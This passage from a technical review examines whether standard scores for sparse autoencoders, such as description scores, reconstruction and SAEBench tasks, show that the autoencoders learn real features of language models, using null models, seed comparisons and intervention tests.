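No one can count recovered features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three null models:

- A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random initial decoder directions, and training changes only the rest.
- A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions, so training can adjust when a latent is active only by changing its threshold.
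- A soft-frozen-decoder SAE can change its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these on 500 million tokens, mainly with activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In the headline results, for BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160, the null models scored close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures. The null models explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs, and scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90. When a classifier had to recognise a labelled concept from a single latent, its accuracy was 0.69 with the null models and 0.72 with the trained SAEs. On RAVEL, which tests causal editing by changing one fact at a time, the null models scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

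No single null model achieved all of these results. The classifier accuracy of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which explained only 57% of the variance, even though its random directions followed the covariance of real activations. The reconstruction and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, which had a classifier accuracy of 0.66. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for the single-latent classifier and 20 for causal editing.

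The classifier test picks the latent that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Among 73,728 latents, some will do this fairly well by chance, which explains the result.

Freezing the decoder is a weak test of description scores because, as Chanin's shuffling experiment showed, these scores do not depend on the decoder's directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn an encoder that responds to real features. The frozen encoder is the proper null model, and it scored much lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while trained SAEs averaged 0.90. But a latent with a random encoder direction can still score above 0.7, so a score at that level is little evidence that an individual latent is a learned feature.

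### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one overall, so much depends on whether it really is a null model. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (random starting direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The learned part can point anywhere perpendicular to the start, including along a true feature. The latent would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

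Latents can also represent a feature jointly. If four latents learn the same feature, the random parts of their directions differ and partly cancel in the sum, which has a similarity of 0.83 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed without learning meaningful directions. The calculation shows that no single latent is likely to match a feature closely, but a latent can match one partly, and the encoder can match it exactly.

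Their own results with stricter limits suggest that the learned part matters a lot. All the SAEs below are BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 that started from evenly distributed random directions.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Single-latent classifier | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
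| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A learned part of just 0.31 closes more than 60% of the gap in explained variance between the completely frozen decoder and the trained SAE, and about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the classifier and editing scores hardly fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But the comparison with the completely frozen decoder shows that much of the soft-frozen SAE's success comes from what it learned, except on the classifier test.

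The soft-frozen results are still a problem for reading a latent's direction as a feature, because mostly random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones. But the results do not show that an SAE can get those scores without learning anything about the activations.

### SAEs for untrained language models

A different kind of null model leaves the SAE alone and randomises the subject model. A language model with random weights has learned nothing from text, so its activations cannot contain learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

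- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as in the trained model;
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output;
- the model as it was at the start of training;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs.

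Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, and the main score was the AUROC on fuzzing. In many settings, the SAEs for random models scored about as well as those for trained models, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance and cosine similarity also differed much less between trained and random models than between either and the control. Loss recovered is not useful here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

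The control also makes it unlikely that shortcuts in the test examples explain the high scores. A scorer that relied on the number or position of the marked tokens should have done well on the control too.

The results were similar with ten times as much training data, in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it, and with dictionaries of different sizes. In Pythia-1B, an SAE with only four active latents per token and a much smaller dictionary reconstructed activations clearly worse but had similar description scores. But description scores fell, especially in later layers, when an SAE was trained on only 1 million tokens.

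### Why random models give describable latents

A model with random weights still maps the same text to the same activations. The word "small" has the same embedding each time it occurs, and random layers transform that embedding without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "small", which is easy to describe and corresponds to a real property of the text. The noise control removes this consistency between occurrences of a word.

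Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show how a random network can preserve such structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE trained on Wx might recover those features even if W is random.

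A random network may also create the appearance of sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated data by summing known features, with about five of 512 active at a time, in 256 dimensions. They compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, and SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the feature sums than the noise. They then passed both datasets through a small MLP with random weights. Afterwards, SAEs reconstructed the two almost equally well at a given sparsity. Good sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the original activations were sums of sparse features. Heap and colleagues do not know whether preserved or newly created structure matters more in the Pythia models.

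### Token entropy

If the latents of random models mostly respond to single words, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent should distinguish them from more abstract ones. Heap and colleagues take the examples used to describe a latent and calculate the share pᵥ of its total activation that falls on each token v in the vocabulary. The token entropy is

H = −(sum over all tokens v of pᵥ log₂ pᵥ)

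It is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, 1 if it is divided equally between two, and 3 if it is divided equally among eight.

In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the expectation that later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. One latent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights and trained embeddings responded to "tasks" in all its top examples, and another responded to "small".

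High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because entropy was highest in the noise control, whose latents had no describable pattern. Entropy and description scores are more informative together. In random models, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average description score does not show this difference, because a latent for one word and a latent for an idea can both score 0.9.

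Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. A latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of 0, although the model has to use context to compute the latent's activation.

### What passing a test is worth

The null results do not hold everywhere. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap between trained and random models in their smallest models than in their largest. An earlier study of chess-playing models found that SAEs revealed much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case. A concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork by a knight, need not be rare or visible in the input.

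This reply also limits what follows from Heap and colleagues' own experiment. SAEs trained on random language models score well because text already contains sparse, nameable properties. Those properties are real, but it would be a mistake to credit them to the subject model's training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

Good scores may therefore be necessary for a good SAE but not sufficient. Suppose that 95% of SAEs that have found real features would pass some test, and that 80% of those that have not would also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that an SAE has found real features by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while failing divides them by 4. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each measure separately, since a large gap is better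 evidence of learning than a high score.

### Different seeds, different latents

If good scores showed that an SAE had found the subject model's features, two SAEs with similar scores should largely agree on those features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

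They paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, SAEs with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

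Latents found by only one SAE could still be easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign text. On average, though, latents shared by more SAEs had higher description scores.

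Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of one SAE's latents were missing from all the others. A defender of SAEs could say that the subject model has more features than each SAE has latents, so each SAE finds a different part of the true list. If each SAE picked its latents at random from such a list, with a 42% chance of including any given feature, only about 1% of one SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The defence could still work if some features are much harder to find than others, and rarely active latents were indeed the least likely to be shared. But larger dictionaries should then agree more, because they have room for more of the list, and they agreed less.

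Agreement also depends on how the SAE is trained. It rose with training time and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the space of activations, and that other divisions are possible.

The latents that do recur are good evidence against the idea that trained SAEs keep mostly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues had suggested this because, after 5% of training, an SAE's reconstructions were already good and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. But if two SAEs started from different random directions and learned the same feature only up to the soft-frozen limit, their latents for it would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. To reach 0.7, both usually have to move much further. Soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds should therefore share almost no latents, even though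 their other scores are close to those of trained SAEs. This comparison is only valid with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from their shared starting point.

### What the unstable latents are

A later study with many more SAEs suggests that latents that fail to recur are less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

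Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This still lowered explained variance and worsened the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable latents did.

The word "substring" also appeared more often in descriptions of unstable latents (39%) than in those of stable ones (11%), and GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. The content of a description may therefore be better evidence than its score. The frequent use of "substring" fits the token entropy results, where the latents of random models also tended to respond to particular strings of text.

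Unstable latents may not be just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs tend to lie in the same region of activation space. If ten features lie in a ten-dimensional part of that space, two SAEs could cover it with quite different sets of ten directions, and neither set would have to match the features. The region would then be reproducible even if its individual latents were not. The evidence is suggestive, but the region is large. The directions of unstable latents effectively spanned 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones.

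SAEs also need more training data to produce matching latents than to get good scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after 5 million tokens, and description scores were sometimes higher than the reference's. But by Paulo and Belrose's matching standard, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Some of the remaining difference might persist even if both SAEs were trained on all 500 million tokens.

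Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents as the data grows, if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same directions. Even SAEs that met these conditions would agree only on the directions that minimise the training loss, and absorption shows that those need not be the true features.

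## Whether good scores predict causal effects and practical use

Latents that don't match the subject model's own features could still be useful, for example for changing the model's behaviour or detecting what a text is about. Description scores test only one of three claims that a researcher might want to make about a latent:

- Its description predicts when it is active.
- Its description predicts how the model's output changes when someone changes the latent's value.
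- It helps with a practical task more than simpler methods do.

A description can predict a latent's activity well without predicting its effects, because activity depends on the encoder and effects depend on the latent's decoder direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

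Zhang and Wang compared the effects by adding each direction, scaled to the same length, to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next token, raising its logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The descriptions "the word 'the'" and "possessive words" would predict activity quite well, but a reader could not tell from them that the two latents push the model towards the same word. This is one pair and one target word, so it only shows that the mismatch can happen. In a wider sample of latent pairs with similar decoder directions, about 21% were active at largely separate positions, but Zhang and Wang do not report the effects of all those pairs.

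### Testing descriptions by intervention

Soon after the first automated descriptions appeared, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. In the observational test, they checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that referred to the described concept, and on no others. In the intervention test, they changed the neuron's value and checked whether the model behaved as if the concept had changed. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A good simulation score is therefore a poor guide to what editing a neuron will do. A weak effect doesn't prove that the description is wrong, however, because the neuron may share its function with many others.

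Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates this latent has no simple pattern, and the latent's detection score was only 0.6. They suggest such cases may become more important as models improve. Describing what activates a latent means approximating all the computation that leads up to it, while its effect on the output may remain simple.

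Their intervention scoring measures how well a description fits the text that the subject model writes while someone is changing the latent:

score = average log p(description | text written with the change) − average log p(description | text written without it)

Another language model, the scorer, supplies the probabilities. Suppose it gives the description "words about reputation" a probability of one in a million after ordinary text and one in 10,000 after text written with the change. The score is then ln 100, or about 4.6.

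A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence from the model's usual predictions.

Paulo and colleagues tested intervention scoring on an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Its latents scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, especially under strong interventions, and their own descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents whose activity was hard to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. The correlation doesn't show that a good description of activity predicts effects badly, because Paulo and colleagues wrote a separate description for each test.

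In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary descriptions of a latent's activity often missed its effects. They then wrote descriptions from the tokens that become more likely when the latent is amplified, or from the tokens whose output vectors best match its decoder direction. These output-based descriptions captured effects better, and combining them with information about activating text gave the best results on both activity and effects.

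*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate input and output scores from that study. The input score measures how well a description captures what activates a latent, and the output score measures how well it captures the latent's effect on the text the model writes. The paper compares Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, with descriptions by GPT-5 and by the paper's own trained explainer. It tests two layers of each subject model, called A and B here.

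| Subject model and layer | Input: default | Input: GPT-5 | Input: SAEExplainer | Output: default | Output: GPT-5 | Output: SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, A | 63 | 77 | 77 | 63 | 63 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, B | 70 | 86 | 84 | 57 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, A | 49 | 63 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B | 56 | 77 | 78 | 69 | 76 | 77 |
| Gemma 2 27B, A | 67 | 73 | 83 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
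| Gemma 2 27B, B | 38 | 47 | 51 | 33 | 40 | 38 |

GPT-5's descriptions scored 5 to 21 points higher than the default ones on input, but on output they ranged from 2 points lower to 7 points higher. A more capable explainer therefore helped much more in describing activity than in describing effects. The unrounded figures are all consistent with samples of 300 latents. If that was the sample size, a score near 65% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

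SAEExplainer did better than GPT-5 on output in five of the six layers. This may be because it receives the latent's decoder direction, inserted into its own activations, instead of reading examples. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. They then had it write several candidate descriptions for each latent, asked another language model to write texts that fitted each candidate, and measured the latent's activation on those texts. They trained the explainer to prefer candidates whose texts produced higher activations.

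This training rewards only the highest activation among a candidate's texts, so it doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. One of SAEExplainer's descriptions is about the programming language Dart and lists several names from Dart code. A text containing those names activated the latent at 135.5, far above the listed maximum of 80.6. The default description, about web development and coding syntax, produced a text with an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's description is clearly better at activating the latent, but this test doesn't show whether it covers everything else the latent responds to.

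### Changing one thing in the input

A description can also predict activity for the wrong reason. A latent that responds to water might seem to detect webbed feet, because birds with webbed feet often appear near water. Held-out examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test for this in the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They use bird photographs labeled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them. For each label, they find up to three latents that together are active on roughly the images that have that label. The matching score is the average F1 score over all labels, minus the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

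They then use an image model to make one change to a photograph, such as turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one, and check the results by hand. The matched latents for the added attribute should become active, and those for the removed attribute should become inactive. If Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched latent is active, the response score is

Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

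Suppose the matched latents for "spotted" are active on 10% of images before the edit and 60% after it, while those for "solid" fall from 70% to 30%. The response score is then 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90, out of a possible 2. Edits to the everyday scenes only remove objects, so the highest possible score there is 1.

On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs trained on CLIP matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their response score peaked early and then fell sharply. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two scores rose and fell together closely. On the everyday scenes, larger dictionaries generally improved matching, but the response score eventually fell for every design except Matryoshka. Across all SAEs for those scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero when up to three latents could match a label, and negative when only one could.

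This is probably a side effect of searching for the best match, because a large dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for something that usually accompanies the labelled object. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score corrects for chance matches, but not for real associations in the photographs.

Both scores clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one, whose response score was near zero. An earlier measure of whether latents have a single meaning barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs. However, an untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than the partly frozen SAEs that nearly matched trained ones on language models. Klotz and colleagues also change the image and observe the latent, so the response score tests what activates a latent but leaves its effect on the model untested.

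### SAEBench's tasks

A description might capture a latent's effects even though those effects are of no practical use. SAEBench therefore combines the usual reconstruction and description scores with tests of what researchers can do with an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues include eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the reconstruction preserves the subject model's predictions |
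| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict which passages activate the latents |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can recognise a labelled concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | How often other latents take over part of a general latent's role |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |
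| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact |

In RAVEL, a researcher might want the subject model to treat Paris as a city in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The test encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent activations from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that changes the country in 80% of cases and preserves the language in 60% would score 0.70.

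The unlearning test selects latents that are often active on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia. It sets them to negative values whenever they would have been active, then checks the model's answers to questions about dangerous biology and about other subjects. Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests, so this score provides little evidence about removing other kinds of knowledge.

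Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other tests. Gated SAEs, which use a separate part of the encoder to determine which latents are active, recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs, which gradually change the sparsity penalty during training. But p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption.

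The clearest example was the Matryoshka design. In SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, it led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, despite its weaker reconstruction. Its advantage was mainly at L0s between 40 and 200. As dictionaries grew, its results on spurious correlation removal generally improved, while those of most other designs got worse. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its nested groups of latents, which represent general and specific concepts at the same time instead of splitting the general ones.

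This result warrants caution. Chanin advises against using two of the five tests, and sparse probing scores barely separated the designs. The Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because the smaller model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly. The evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere is stronger than the evidence that one design is best overall.

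### Which scores go with which tasks

Zhang and Wang reanalysed 246 SAEBench SAEs to see which scores predicted success on the benchmark's tasks. Reconstruction, measured by the loss, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with RAVEL and 0.77 with targeted probe perturbation. With unlearning, the correlation was −0.56 for reconstruction and 0.49 for description scores. A score that combined reconstruction with description quality correlated at 0.46 with spurious correlation removal, but only 0.26 with sparse probing. A score that predicts better results on some tasks can therefore predict worse results on others.

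Reconstruction and description scores were also negatively correlated, at −0.66 overall and −0.88 in dictionaries with 4,096 latents. Zhang and Wang conclude that a small SAE has to capture less of the activation to get latents with a single meaning.

Differences in L0 could produce much of this pattern. The SAEs in each group had the same number of latents but very different L0s, and raising L0 improves reconstruction but often lowers description scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that reconstruction and description scores conflict when L0 is fixed. Higher L0 also improves scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, which may explain part of their correlation with reconstruction.

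Zhang and Wang offer a different explanation, that an SAE can't change a concept it hasn't captured. This is plausible for RAVEL, where Karvonen and colleagues insert the edited reconstruction without adding back the SAE's original error, so a bad reconstruction directly damages the result. But in targeted probe perturbation, they typically add the error back. Reconstruction also can't be the only thing that matters for RAVEL, since Matryoshka SAEs scored best on it despite their worse reconstruction.

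Agreement with another description score is much weaker evidence of usefulness than success on a task. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a score that doesn't need a language model as a judge and instead measures how strongly an SAE's latents differ between two contrasting stories about the same subject, and how far they depart from their average activity over all the stories. The original version had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. Subtracting a penalty for less sparse SAEs, with a weight chosen to maximise agreement, raised the correlation to 0.71. Since greater sparsity often improves description scores anyway, part of the increase may come from measuring sparsity. Gulko and colleagues did not test whether SAEs with higher scores were more useful.

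Average description scores can also hide problems in the latents that matter most in practice. Zhang and Wang rank latents by dominance, their average share of the total latent activation on a token. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of this total. To test each description, a language model used it to rank three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. Random guessing would get the whole order right one time in six.

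The most dominant quarter of latents had a description score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and appeared in only about two thirds of the SAEs, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often. The most dominant latents also had more near-duplicates with similar decoder directions. Someone using an SAE to trace the model's computation would encounter the most dominant latents more often than an average over all latents suggests.

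### Simpler methods on the same tasks

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. Someone who wants to detect or change a concept also needs to know whether an SAE does this better than a method without one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and later studies compared SAEs with other methods more directly.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on probing in conditions where a dictionary of meaningful latents should help, such as few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data that differs from the training data. SAE-based classifiers sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to the set of ordinary classifiers to choose from did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple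 methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which means pushing their output towards a chosen concept, and for detecting concepts in their activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

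The steering result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the latents. *AxBench* used latents whose existing descriptions named the concept, and those descriptions were based on the text that activated the latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents rarely had both a clear pattern of activity and a clear effect on the output. Removing latents with weak effects improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. SAEs can therefore steer better than *AxBench* suggests, but researchers who choose latents by descriptions of what activates them will often choose the wrong ones.

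Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited results of this kind when it gave basic SAE research lower priority in 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs and were simpler to use. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team still found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing problems in datasets, and Google later released a new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2.

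The team also warned that averaging description scores equally over latents doesn't penalise an SAE for having a few latents that are active very often and hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang's later results on dominance support this concern.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Probing and steering tasks start with a concept that someone has already chosen, often with labelled examples. A supervised method can be trained directly on that concept, while an SAE works only if it happens to have learned a suitable latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues therefore argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong job. The main advantage of SAEs is that they need no labels, so they can reveal concepts that a researcher hadn't thought to look for.

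In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors representing whole texts, such as news headlines, and selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked. A language model then described each selected latent, and the researchers used the description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with.

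This practical success depends mainly on predicting activity. Once a researcher has used the SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, they can test it on new headlines without the SAE. The test doesn't depend on whether the latent matches a feature of the network that produced the vectors, or on what would happen if someone changed the latent's value.

Using SAEs to discover unexpected behaviour in a language model is more demanding, because a latent may have no influence on the model's answers. Researchers can use the latent's description to decide where to look, but they still have to change the latent or the input and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

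## Rebuilding whole activations from descriptions

The usual description scores evaluate latents one at a time. But an activation is a combination of latents, and explaining it from descriptions alone requires working out which of many thousands are active on a given token. Descriptions that score well individually can still be inadequate for this when used together.

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents, 50 of which are active on a token. A scorer reads all the descriptions, finds the 50, and wrongly predicts that 1% of the others are active. On a single latent, the same error rates would give a balanced accuracy of 0.995. But 1% of 15,950 is about 160, so fewer than a quarter of the roughly 210 predicted latents are really active.

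These errors can make the reconstruction worse than predicting that nothing is active. If every active latent has strength 1 and the directions are roughly perpendicular, the 160 wrong latents add a squared error of about 160, while an empty prediction would have an error of only 50. If the scorer keeps 50 of the 210 latents at random, about 12 are right, and the 38 missing latents and 38 wrong ones give an error of 76. Even with the right number of latents, a prediction has a lower error than an empty one only if more than half of its latents are correct.

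### Replacing an encoder with descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested a whole set of descriptions in this way:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32 latents active per token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.
3. Llama 3 8B read each description together with a passage, and predicted how active the latent was on the last token, from 0 to 10. As in ordinary simulation, the prediction was the expected value.
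4. They calibrated the predictions and kept the 32 largest.
5. The transcoder's decoder turned these into an MLP output, which they inserted into Pythia to measure its loss on the next token.

With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

The calibration was necessary because Llama predicted high values far too often. Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which replaces each prediction with the true latent activation of the same rank. If a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This corrects how often each latent is active but not the order of the predictions, so the error remains if Llama gives a higher value to an inactive token than to an active one.

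Simulating every latent from calibrated descriptions gave about the same loss as setting the transcoder's output to zero. Pythia's loss matched that of a version trained on only 10% to 15% of the data, compared with 25% when the transcoder used its real encoder. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. Without calibration, the loss was close to that of a barely trained model.

Paulo and Belrose blame false positives. Before calibration, Llama correctly rejected about 80% of inactive latents (its specificity). It wrongly predicted that the other 20% were active, which comes to about 6,500 latents per token, when only 32 should be active. Calibration removed most of these false positives but also set many correct predictions to zero.

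Part of the failure came from the calibration. Paulo and Belrose were limited to predictions for 10,000 passages, and an average latent is active on about ten of those, so its cutoff depended on only a handful of examples. When they used the real distribution instead of an estimate from this sample, the rewritten model did better than with zeros.

EleutherAI studied the separate sources of error in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents and 50 active per token. Llama 3.1 8B identified only 42% of the active latents from their descriptions, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B identified 44%. It rejected about 90% of the inactive ones, leaving about 13,000 false positives per token. EleutherAI estimates that a usable reconstruction would need a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%. Counting only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence left about 170 latents per token, but these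 almost never included an active one.

The strength of the active latents was also hard to predict. Even when EleutherAI told the scorer nothing about inactive latents and tested it only on active ones, its predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.2 or less. This is much lower than many simulation scores, but ordinary simulation scores also reflect how well the scorer separates active tokens from inactive ones.

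A perfect list of active latents may not be necessary. EleutherAI used the true values of only the most active 20% and got a KL divergence of the same order as with the full SAE. However, missing one of these strong latents could raise the divergence above 10 nats.

The latents may still be possible to describe, since the scorers were Llama models from 2024 and one sentence leaves little room for exceptions. Detection and fuzzing scores were also still useful for comparing latents, since those with higher scores had fewer errors of both kinds. But a detection score of 0.9, which looks good in a test with 100 inactive passages, is far too low when the scorer has to reject 131,000 latents on every token.

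### Natural language autoencoders

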